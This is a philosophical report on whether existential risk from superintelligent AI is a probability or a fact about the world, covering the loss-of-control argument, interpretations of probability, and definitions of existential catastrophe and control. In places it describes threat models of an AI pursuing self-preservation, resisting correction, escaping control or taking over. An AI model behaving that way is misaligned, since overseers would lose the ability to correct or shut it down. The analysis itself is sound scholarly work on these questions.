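# Existential risk from superintelligent AI: can the loss of human control be stated as a probability or as a fact about the world?

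## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI is that people may build machines far more capable than themselves, find that they cannot correct those machines, and never regain the power to decide their own future. A superintelligence here means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the potential value of its future (philosophers dispute the exact definition), and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer decide, correct or reverse what shapes their collective future. Humans would have lost control if they went extinct, but also if they lived on, perhaps in comfort, with no say in what happened to them.

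Writers disagree about how likely superintelligent AI is to cause an existential catastrophe and, less openly, about what sort of claim they are making. Some state the danger as a probability, while others state it as a fact about the world, for instance that such a catastrophe can happen or that it follows from what a superintelligence is. Claims about what exists or can exist are called "ontological", after ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies being.

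### The premises and where they came from

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence may pursue goals that conflict with human goals.
3. If it did, humans could not correct it.
4. The result would be permanent.

Therefore, building a superintelligence could permanently end humanity's control over its future.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds the worry in the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines "to take control" at some stage. Most of premises 2 and 3 come from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that checkers programs could beat their own programmers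 after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans in every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He favoured building it early because he thought human survival depended on it. The permanence in premise 4 comes mostly from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating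 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth on his list of ways intelligent life could end suddenly, below nuclear holocaust. He ranked the list roughly by probability but said he meant the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion.

Many recent writers grant premise 1. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes for the sake of discussion that systems exist that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. He replies to skeptics that the concern is the same even if current methods fail or the work takes many decades, as long as somebody eventually builds such systems.

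Premise 2 usually rests on two theses, which Kasirzadeh sets out. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence and its goals vary independently, so a superintelligence could have disastrous goals as readily as good ones. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligence would preserve itself and pursue its goal by any means necessary, which could include removing humans who stand in the way. In an example that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The orthogonality thesis supports only the word "may" in premise 2, since it leaves open which goals a real superintelligence would have. The instrumental convergence thesis gives the premise more support because it provides a reason to expect conflict even where the goal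 looks harmless.

Premise 3 can be read in two ways. In Wiener's version, the machine need not resist anyone. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched it off at any time, but he didn't know he should. On the more alarming reading, a superintelligence works against the people who try to correct it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. It also distinguishes the capability of AI systems to undermine human control from their propensity to do so, meaning how often and why they would. Evidence about capability bears on premise 3 and evidence about propensity bears on premise 2, and a researcher could have plenty of one kind but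 very little of the other.

Premise 4 tends to get less attention than it needs. *The Singapore Consensus* requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and people have got out of situations with no clear path out. The argument also has an earlier gap. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out that much of the discussion aims to establish that AI systems might seize vast power, and that someone still has to show that this would disempower humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans could lose control through enough disruption from AI, even if no AI gained it. Such a loss would not depend on premise 2.

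Versions of the argument differ in how strong their conclusions are. Bostrom wrote that we *might* make a mistake and give a superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is *likely* to lead to loss of control. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, concludes that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. To get from "can" to "will", he needs the further premise, missing from the list above, that incentives and coordination problems will lead somebody to build such AI if it is possible. Dung's conclusion therefore requires much stronger evidence than Bostrom's.

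### Three kinds of probability, and expected value

Cotra's "likely" is ambiguous, because philosophers use "probability" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts: a person's degree of confidence in a claim, the support that evidence gives to it, and a physical feature of systems. This report calls these credence, evidential probability and objective chance, respectively.

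Anna has one ticket in a village raffle with a single prize. She feels lucky and is 20% confident that she will win, so her credence is 20%. Her only evidence is a poster on which the organisers state that they have sold ten tickets. On that evidence, the probability that she wins is 10%, regardless of how she feels. But the organisers sold ten more tickets after they put the poster up, so there are twenty tickets in the draw and her objective chance of winning is 5%.

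The expected value of the ticket is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that Anna wins,

expected value = *p* × £100 + (1 − *p*) × £0.

This comes to £20 by her credence, £10 by the evidence and £5 by the objective chance, so anyone who quotes an expected value has to say which probability they used. The same calculation works for losses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), one option carries a probability of 1 in 1,000 that one person will die, and another a probability of 1 in 100,000 that fifty people will. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so a person who counts deaths equally and goes by expected value must choose the option that risks fifty deaths. Someone who thinks large disasters deserve extra caution will find that hard to accept,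 especially when the disaster is an existential catastrophe.

Now replace the raffle with the sentence "there is a 10% risk that superintelligence will permanently end human control".

If the speaker means her 10% as a credence, she is describing her own state of mind. A colleague who says 60% is describing his, so the two do not contradict each other. *Precise Credences* reports that most theorists now treat the number as a property of the believer's attitude, not as part of what she believes. On that account, she believes to degree 0.1 that the catastrophe will happen, which is different from believing that the risk is 10%.

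If she means an evidential probability, she is making a claim about a body of evidence, and she can be sincere and still be wrong. On this reading, a colleague who looks at the same evidence and says 60% contradicts her. She should also explain to him which evidence she means and how it yields a number at all.

If she means an objective chance, her sentence is about the world and would be true or false even if nobody had ever thought about AI. But it is hard to say what corresponds to the drum in this case. Physicists can give the probability that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004, because they can observe a great many radium atoms, whereas nobody has a series of superintelligences to observe.

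Bostrom specified that by "probability" he meant "the best current subjective estimate". This falls somewhere between credence and evidential probability, because it is a person's estimate but has to be the best one that present knowledge allows.

"Risk" is ambiguous too. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes five technical meanings, four of which can be illustrated with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers, meaning an unwanted event that may or may not happen. Smoking is itself a risk, meaning a cause of such events. The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life, which may be as high as 50%, is a probability. The total risk from smoking is an expected value, which is the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. The fifth meaning comes from decision theory, where people decide "under risk" only when they know the probabilities. By that usage, people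 who make decisions about superintelligence are deciding under uncertainty rather than risk, because they don't know the probabilities. So a person who calls superintelligence an existential risk may mean only that it could cause a catastrophe, without having a percentage in mind.

### Four senses of "ontological"

Once the percentage is gone, there are at least four things that someone could mean by calling the danger ontological.

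In one sense, a danger exists whether or not anyone has assessed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk because the species has no poison. By the same reasoning, someone who mistakes an adder for a grass snake runs a risk without knowing it. An AI system might likewise have a disposition to resist correction that no test has revealed, and it would already be dangerous. Bostrom uses "risk" differently. Before the first atomic explosion, some people were concerned that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he counts it as an existential risk at the time because people then had grounds to give it some probability. In the encyclopedia's sense, there was never any such risk. That sense still allows for probabilities,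 because an objective chance also exists whether or not anyone assesses it. A person who wants to avoid likelihoods altogether has to say that the danger consists in something else, such as a disposition.

A different claim is that the catastrophe is possible, however likely it is. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the Vulnerable World hypothesis. Whether one exists depends on physics and biology, and superintelligence matters because it might quickly find what people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. The claim that a catastrophe is possible doesn't tell us its probability. An event with a positive probability can happen, but philosophers dispute whether everything that can happen has a positive probability,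 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on probability.

Knowing that a disaster is possible can guide action even without a probability. An engineer can remove a fire hazard by replacing a flammable material with one that cannot burn, without estimating how often there will be sparks. But many disasters are possible, so knowing that a disaster is possible is not enough to decide whether it deserves attention. Nielsen's concern also involves probability, since he worries that dangerous capabilities are both latent in the universe and *likely* to be discovered.

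One could also argue that loss of control follows from what a superintelligence is. Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a slave whose master wants him both clever and obedient, and concluded that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." If that holds for every possible superintelligence, then whoever builds one loses control of it, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will build one. This claim is far harder to establish than the claim that loss of control is possible. Wiener supported it with an analogy to the Greek philosopher slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He also advised us to be quite sure of the purpose we put into the machine, which seems to assume that people could get the purpose right and is hard to reconcile with the idea that control must fail.

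In the remaining sense, superintelligence threatens a way of being human, namely living as creatures who decide, at least collectively, how things go. Bostrom offers a parallel for a single person. He puts a lifetime prison sentence in the same class as death because it irreversibly cripples someone's potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. He describes that loss in terms of potential, whereas someone who calls humanity's loss ontological means that people would be a different kind of being from the day it happened, whatever the following centuries turned out to be worth. That may explain well why the loss would matter, but it gives no reason to think the loss is coming.

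A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and writers on the subject do not share a single view of what kind of thing the risk is. Nielsen, who makes the claim about possibility, thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, and that arguments about whether a "rogue" system escapes control distract from it. Kasirzadeh stays neutral between quantitative and qualitative readings of risk to draw on both.

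Whether anyone can estimate the probability of losing control depends on what kind of claim the argument makes. If the claim is that loss of control follows from the nature of superintelligence, it still needs a proof, and a survey of expert opinion would be irrelevant. If the claim is a credence, a survey can show what experts believe, but not that anyone else should believe it. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found no expert consensus on how likely loss of control is, and proposed trying to quantify the probability that each of the most promising control strategies would succeed. That is worth doing only if there is a probability that researchers can get right or wrong.

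## Existential catastrophe as lost potential or lost expected value

Researchers can't be right or wrong about the probability of an existential catastrophe until they have settled what counts as one. "An event that ends humanity or destroys most of the potential value of its future" is good enough for most conversations, but its meaning depends on what "potential" means. If humanity's potential is what it could still become, then whether a catastrophe has happened depends on what is still possible. If its potential is how well we should expect things to go, then the definition already includes probabilities, and nobody can call superintelligence an existential danger without relying on some of them.

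Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed existing definitions and concluded that potential, properly understood, is just expected value. She says her argument is not watertight.

### Why extinction is too narrow

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like it because it is crisp and everybody understands it. Greaves adds the word "premature". Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and dying out after billions of good years would not be a catastrophe. (Who counts as "humanity" is a separate problem, since our descendants may not belong to our species.)

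Extinction may come long after the real damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But it seems more accurate to call the regime's takeover the catastrophe, because once nobody could remove the regime, some disaster was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

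Other terrible outcomes need not bring extinction forward. Greaves mentions a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human goals) that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas. Anyone who counts only extinctions would have to classify this outcome as survival.

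An existential catastrophe can instead be defined as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Greaves uses this definition but points out that it works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some people disagree that it would be, either because they care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness, or because they think humans do so much harm to other species that the world would be better off without them. These people could still dread a permanent worldwide dictatorship, but they would need to compare it to something other than extinction to express how bad it would be.

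### The best future still possible

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded his 2002 definition, and the new version is probably the most cited. It covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) still uses it in *Extinction of the human species*. Bostrom lists four ways such a catastrophe could happen. Humanity could die out early. It could stagnate and never reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest control over nature it could feasibly achieve. It could reach maturity with severe flaws it could not fix, for instance if machines that feel nothing replaced conscious beings. Or it could reach maturity in good condition and later ruin its prospects.

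Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition from *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On either definition, a catastrophe can happen without anything getting worse. Ord compares a civilisation that permanently gives up technological progress to a child whose parents choose not to educate her. The decision doesn't make her suffer at the time, but it may deprive her of most of the life she could have had.

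Ord deliberately declined to define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. An obvious candidate is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves illustrates how potential in this sense could shrink, using the example of someone who skips a party where she would have met her soulmate. A lifelong relationship with that person was possible in the afternoon and is perhaps impossible by midnight. On this definition, an existential catastrophe would be an event after which the best future still possible for humanity is far worse than the best one possible before. The definition doesn't use probabilities, so it would suit anyone who wants to state the danger as a fact about what can happen.

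Greaves has two objections to defining humanity's potential as the best future that remains possible. The first is that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate it atom for atom. The probability is extremely small, but the best possible future would still be as good after extinction as before. Extinction would then not reduce humanity's potential, so the definition would not count it as an existential catastrophe and would be of little use.

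The other objection doesn't depend on exotic physics. In the case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. For illustration, we can assign a value of 100 to a free future, 1 to a future under the dictatorship and 0 to extinction, and assume that a free future had a probability of 80% before the takeover.

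| | Value | Probability before the takeover | Probability after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| Dictatorship until the end | 1 | 20% | 99% |
| Immediate extinction | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The expected value falls from 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, a loss of about 97.5%. The best possible future is still worth 100, so someone who measures potential by that future must conclude that humanity lost none of its potential in the takeover.

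Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people worried about existential catastrophes want to prevent. If it is one and humanity luckily escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent. They concluded that "potential isn't binary" and redefined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

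The 97.5% figure depends on how little life under the dictatorship is worth. Suppose instead that the ruler is a superintelligence that treats people well, and that someone rates such a future at 90. By her figures, the takeover lowers expected value from 98 to 90.1, a loss of only 8%. Humanity has almost certainly lost control for good, but no existential catastrophe has happened. So the argument that superintelligence could permanently end human control does not show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. That also requires arguing that a future without control would be worth very little, which is a question of value that evidence about how AI systems behave cannot settle.

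### The formula for lost expected value

Greaves makes the idea of lost expected value exact. Let C be the event in question, and let X be the event that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Write *E* for expected value on the present evidence, *E*(C) for expected value once we have shifted the probabilities so that C is certain, and *E*(X) for the same thing with X. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

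*E* − *E*(C) > α × (*E* − *E*(X)),

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.9. In words, C has to cost more than that fraction of what immediate extinction would cost.

The formula includes extinction to isolate the value that depends on humanity. Suppose aliens whom we will never meet have lives worth 1,000 on the same scale. The takeover then lowers the expected value of the whole universe from 1,080.2 to 1,001.99, or by about 7%, which seems small for a catastrophe. But immediate extinction would have lowered it by only 80.2, since the aliens would live on without us. The takeover's loss of 78.21 is 97.5% of that, the same share as without the aliens.

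Because the formula compares a loss with the expected value remaining at the time, a small loss can qualify when little remains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord hold that later losing the hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, since most of the remaining expected value would be lost. With the figures in the table, losing that hope lowers expected value from 1.99 to 1, a drop of just under half, which would miss even a 50% cut-off. If life under the dictatorship were worth 0.1 instead of 1, the drop would be 91% and would count. In both cases humanity loses about one point, compared with about 78 in the takeover.

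If people do escape, expected value rises sharply again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. On their account, the takeover was still a catastrophe, and enormous good luck later made up for it.

### Finding out about a catastrophe

The probabilities can shift to make C certain in two ways, which can give opposite answers. Greaves separates them with a case she calls "Secret lock-in", where lock-in is a state of the world that the people living in it can no longer change. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows. Then one day everybody finds out. Greaves's intuition is that the takeover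 was the catastrophe, and that when everybody found out, they only learned that a catastrophe had already happened.

Conditioning gives the wrong answer here. Conditioning on an event means discarding every possibility in which it doesn't happen. Suppose that, on people's evidence before the discovery, there are 1,000 equally likely cases. In 100 of them, the regime is permanent and the future is worth 1. In the other 900, people overthrow it and the future is worth 100. The expected value is 90.1. People discover compelling evidence of lock-in in 50 of the 100 permanent cases and, misleadingly, in one of the other 900. If we condition on the discovery, only those 51 cases remain, and the expected value drops to about 2.9. Under the formula, the discovery was an existential catastrophe that destroyed 97% of the future's expected value, although it only informed people.

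In counterfactual imaging, we keep all 1,000 cases and work out what would happen in each if people made the discovery, changing only what the discovery itself would cause. Finding evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in, so the 100 permanent cases stay permanent. In the other 900, people still overthrow the regime despite misleading evidence that they can't, and expected value stays at 90.1. If the news made the resistance lose heart and disband, some of the 900 would end badly too. Expected value would then correctly fall, because the discovery would have done real damage.

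Imaging excludes what philosophers call backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an event back to its likely causes. An example is the claim that if people found compelling evidence of lock-in, the regime would probably be permanent. Greaves takes imaging from the debate over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a sealed box alone or also take a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the sealed box only if she foresaw that you would take it alone. Taking only the sealed box is excellent evidence that the fortune is inside, but it doesn't put it there. Conditioning therefore favours taking only the sealed box, while imaging favours taking both.

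She doubts that using conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources. People cannot make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so they would gain nothing by avoiding evidence. Still, whether we use conditioning affects when we date the catastrophe. If engineers discover that a superintelligence has been beyond correction since its release, we want to be able to say that the catastrophe was the release.

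Imaging works less well for the takeover itself. Relative to what people know beforehand, "a dictatorship takes over" is bad news, but with these figures it is not an existential catastrophe. Even if a free future had been certain, expected value would fall only from 100 to 90.1. To get the result we want, we have to image on "a *permanent* dictatorship takes over", which lowers expected value to 1. The takeover is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the truth its description includes.

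Defining existential catastrophe as lost expected value also means that a catastrophe can stop counting as one after people learn of it. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known it since. The evidence available in 2023 already makes the dictatorship certain, so taking it as certain doesn't lower expected value, and it is not an existential catastrophe relative to that evidence. Greaves suggests that it was one relative to the evidence people had before it happened. She adds that theories of scientific confirmation face a similar puzzle about how evidence that scientists already have can support a theory, and that whatever solves that puzzle should work here too.

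### Chances instead of evidence

Using objective chances could avoid these problems. An existential catastrophe would then occur between two times if expected value, calculated from the objective chances at each time, fell by a large enough fraction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that they had objective probabilities in mind, but did not specify which ones. In Secret lock-in, the chance that the regime will last is close to 1 whether or not anybody knows it. Expected value therefore collapses at the takeover, and the discovery does not change it further. On this definition, whether an existential catastrophe has occurred is a fact about the world, although it is still a fact about probabilities.

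Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value requires chances other than those of fundamental physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at all times, so expected value never changes and nothing could count as a catastrophe under this definition. Greaves argues that higher-level theories have genuine chances of their own, which she calls macrotheoretical because they belong to a large-scale description of the world. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if its atoms obey deterministic laws. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that estimate seems to be something he could have been right or wrong about.

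It is unclear which description of the world should supply the chance. Chemistry, psychology and political science all describe it at a much higher level than microphysics, and different theories can give the same event different chances. Suppose a company is about to release a superintelligence. A political scientist who knows how such companies behave might put the chance of a takeover after the release at 10%, while an engineer who could describe the system's inner workings completely might find that it is bound to take over. The release would destroy about a tenth of expected value by the political scientist's figure and nearly all of it by the engineer's. It is also hard to say whether the 10% is a chance at all or only reflects what the political scientist doesn't know about the system.

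Greaves sees three options. One level of description may be the right one, though someone would have to explain why. Or an event may be an existential catastrophe at one level and not at another. Or we can drop chances and return to probabilities based on evidence. She leans towards evidence because relativity to levels seems unhelpfully complicated, but she thinks someone more worried about past catastrophes could reasonably keep chances.

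### Whether potential reduces to expected value

Greaves rejects two measures of potential: the best possible future, and the value we should expect if humanity followed the best course of action open to it. She objects to the second because many of the catastrophes people fear consist in humanity not following that course. A dictatorship, for example, could end tomorrow if the dictator and his guards behaved as well as possible. The remaining measure is expected value, which her own definition already uses. She concludes that definitions in terms of potential, when they work, are equivalent to hers, and that dropping the word "potential" would be less confusing.

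A defender of a purely modal definition, one that mentions only what is and isn't possible, can reply that Bostrom and Ord never meant strict possibility. Bostrom explains that an irremediable flaw is one that "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right", and waiting for a quantum fluctuation would not count as feasible. Greaves anticipates this reply and argues that any useful distinction between bare possibilities and live ones must be based on how probable they are, which leads back to expected value.

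Being able to do something seems to be more than having some probability of doing it. Imagine a prisoner who has a single guess at the six-digit code that opens her cell, so the probability that she gets out is one in a million. Another prisoner knows his code but is so afraid of the world outside that the probability that he will use it is also one in a million. Only the second prisoner is able to leave, in the ordinary sense. A modal definition could therefore use ability, so that humanity's potential is the best future that people are able to bring about, given what they know and control.

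This reply also helps with the case of the dictator who could step down, if only the abilities of the people he rules count. The difficulty may not arise if a superintelligence is in charge, because no human could end its rule by behaving better (unless the machine counts as part of "humanity").

The reply is weaker where ability comes in degrees. In the example of the dictatorship that might be overthrown, people have about a one in a hundred chance of succeeding. If that chance is enough to count as an ability, they lost no potential in the takeover. If it isn't, we have to specify how high the chance would need to be, and that threshold is a probability.

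A defender could also accept the verdict Greaves wants to avoid, that the takeover is not yet an existential catastrophe. The defender can still say that it creates a 99% risk of one, which is reason enough to prevent it. This also fits how people talk about near misses, since a plane that almost crashed did not crash. Greaves herself considers a similar definition reasonable. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *actual* value of humanity's future. Whether the takeover was a catastrophe then depends on what actually happens, not on how likely escape was. If people never escape, it was a catastrophe, and if they do escape, it probably wasn't.

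Under this definition, people living through an existential catastrophe could never be sure that it was one. Some trivial events would also count as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines that someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe, a conclusion she finds a little strange but perhaps correct. The definition also has to measure loss against what would otherwise have happened. If several things might have happened instead, weighting them by their chances would bring probabilities back into the definition.

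Potential and expected value differ most clearly when people have good options they are unlikely to take. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Imagine that people become so comfortable that each generation almost certainly won't try for something much better, even though it is free to. The expected value of their future might be as low as under the dictatorship. But it would be odd to say they had lost their potential, just as it would be odd to say so of a gifted pianist who never practises.

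The two definitions also give different results for a disaster that everyone sees coming. Suppose that a free future had a probability of only 0.1% before the takeover. If an inescapable dictatorship then arrives, expected value falls from 1.099 to 1, a loss of 9%, although the value of the best possible future falls from 100 to 1. Greaves notes that an outcome that was already close to certain would not count as an existential catastrophe on her approach. (Immediate extinction always counts, because other losses are measured against it.) If people believe that somebody is bound to build a superintelligence and that it is bound to end human control without killing everyone, then relative to their own evidence, the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense when it came. They could still say that the catastrophe happened earlier, when the takeover became unavoidable.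 But if it was unavoidable all along, a good future was never possible, so humanity had no potential to lose even under the modal definition.

Greaves is right that strict possibility is no basis for a definition, but it doesn't follow that potential is expected value. In ordinary use, "potential" is closer to what people are able to do. A definition based on ability would let someone say, in clear-cut cases, that superintelligence could destroy humanity's potential without assigning any numbers. But a large share of the cases that worry people leave a slim chance of recovery, and judging those would still require numbers.

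### How much, for whom and for how long

Greaves does not fix the fraction α. She suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague and the fraction should be vague in the same way. Ord wrote that very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe, and Forethought's *Better Futures* uses the term for a near-total loss of value this century. An event that destroyed 60% of expected value would be an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the other standards. Two people who both put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% may therefore be worried about different events.

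The choice would matter less if almost all likely futures were either very good or very bad, since few events would then fall near the cut-off. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that they are. In its main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The lock-in would therefore be worse than the extinction risk, though a 5% loss is far below any proposed cut-off.

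Lock-in is therefore different from existential catastrophe, and people can lock in good arrangements as well as bad ones. People disagree about how often the two overlap. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, replied that most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would be existential catastrophes. That reply relies on an intuition about how value is distributed across possible futures, which nobody has a way to test.

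If we use a cut-off, it also matters how we divide history into events. If ten developments each remove a fifth of the remaining expected value, none of them is an existential catastrophe, but together they remove 89% of the original value. Convergence Analysis thinks the term should cover losses so gradual that no single event looks catastrophic. The definition in terms of chances handles such losses better than the one in terms of events, because we can apply it to a whole century as easily as to a year.

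On the evidential definition, an event is an existential catastrophe only relative to someone's evidence at some time. Greaves accepts this and leaves open whether to use the speaker's evidence, or perhaps the evidence available to humanity as a whole. A company that has tested its own superintelligence may know things about it that the public does not. Releasing the system could then be an existential catastrophe relative to the company's evidence but not the public's.

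Her preferred definition also requires that the loss be permanent. Otherwise it would cover a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything good still to come, but the future from 2200 onwards would be as promising as before. Requiring permanence excludes this case, but it seems to bring back the problem with the escape hatch. If people do overthrow the dictatorship, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. In a footnote, Greaves suggests asking whether, for every later date, the event removes a large fraction of the expected value of the future from that date onwards. If we use the expectations that people should have at the time of the event, the takeover passes this test and the sadist's crime does not, but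 a loss can then count as permanent even though it later ends.

The length of time we consider also matters if a regime might fall by chance. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* observed that even an AI dictator whose values never changed could have reasons to randomise its actions, which might eventually give people a way out. A 1% chance of escape per century adds up to about 63% over a hundred centuries. Bostrom made a similar point about stagnation, which is less likely to last through a longer period. A regime that outlasts everyone now alive may therefore be almost certain to end one day, and how much humanity loses to it depends on how much of the future is left by then.

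## What it means for humanity to lose control of its future

If a superintelligence took over and ruled kindly, humanity could lose control permanently and still keep most of the expected value of its future. Whether that future would lack anything important depends on what control is.

### Control as a relation

Control is a relation between someone who decides and something their decisions shape. A shipowner at home controls her ship's voyage even though the captain chooses the course, because she can find out where he is going, order him to turn around, and replace him at the next port. If he stops answering her messages and never stops at a port, she has lost control, even if he happens to take the ship where she wanted.

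Anyone who claims humanity will lose control has to say who will lose it, over what, and whether they could get it back. People who delegate decisions to AI keep control as long as they can tell what it is doing and take the decisions back.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives what is now the closest thing to an official definition. It defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system comes to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining human control and have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The propensity could arise by accident, or somebody might instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because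 they think it deserves to be free.

If a perfectly obedient superintelligence kept a dictator in power for good, nearly all of humanity would lose any say in its future. This would still not be loss of control in the official sense, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control, because the dictator would control it.

The official definition also concerns control over AI systems, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code as referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A laboratory could lose that ability with one model while everybody else went on deciding their future. People might also be able to shut down every model and still have no influence over where their civilisation is heading.

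Definitions differ on whether control can return. The 2025 edition of the safety report required only that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 wording includes cases where people could regain it through enormous sacrifice. Loss of control in the official sense is therefore not always permanent, and anyone who thinks it would be has to argue for that separately. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many definitions and noted that the EU Code does not imply irreversibility. They proposed grading events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so their scale has no obvious place for a future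 in which people survive without power.

### Whether humanity has ever had control

No person or institution has ever made decisions for all of humanity, and much of history seems to be a by-product of decisions about other things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when each party is free, for a while, to make an uncompetitive choice. If that is right, it is unclear what control a superintelligence could take from us.

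Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives people a larger role in directing technology. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also decide to open the door, or hire others to open it. This is a good reply to the view that technology develops by itself, but it shows only that some people made each choice. Humanity as a whole does not choose a nuclear arms race, for example, even though every step in one is a human choice.

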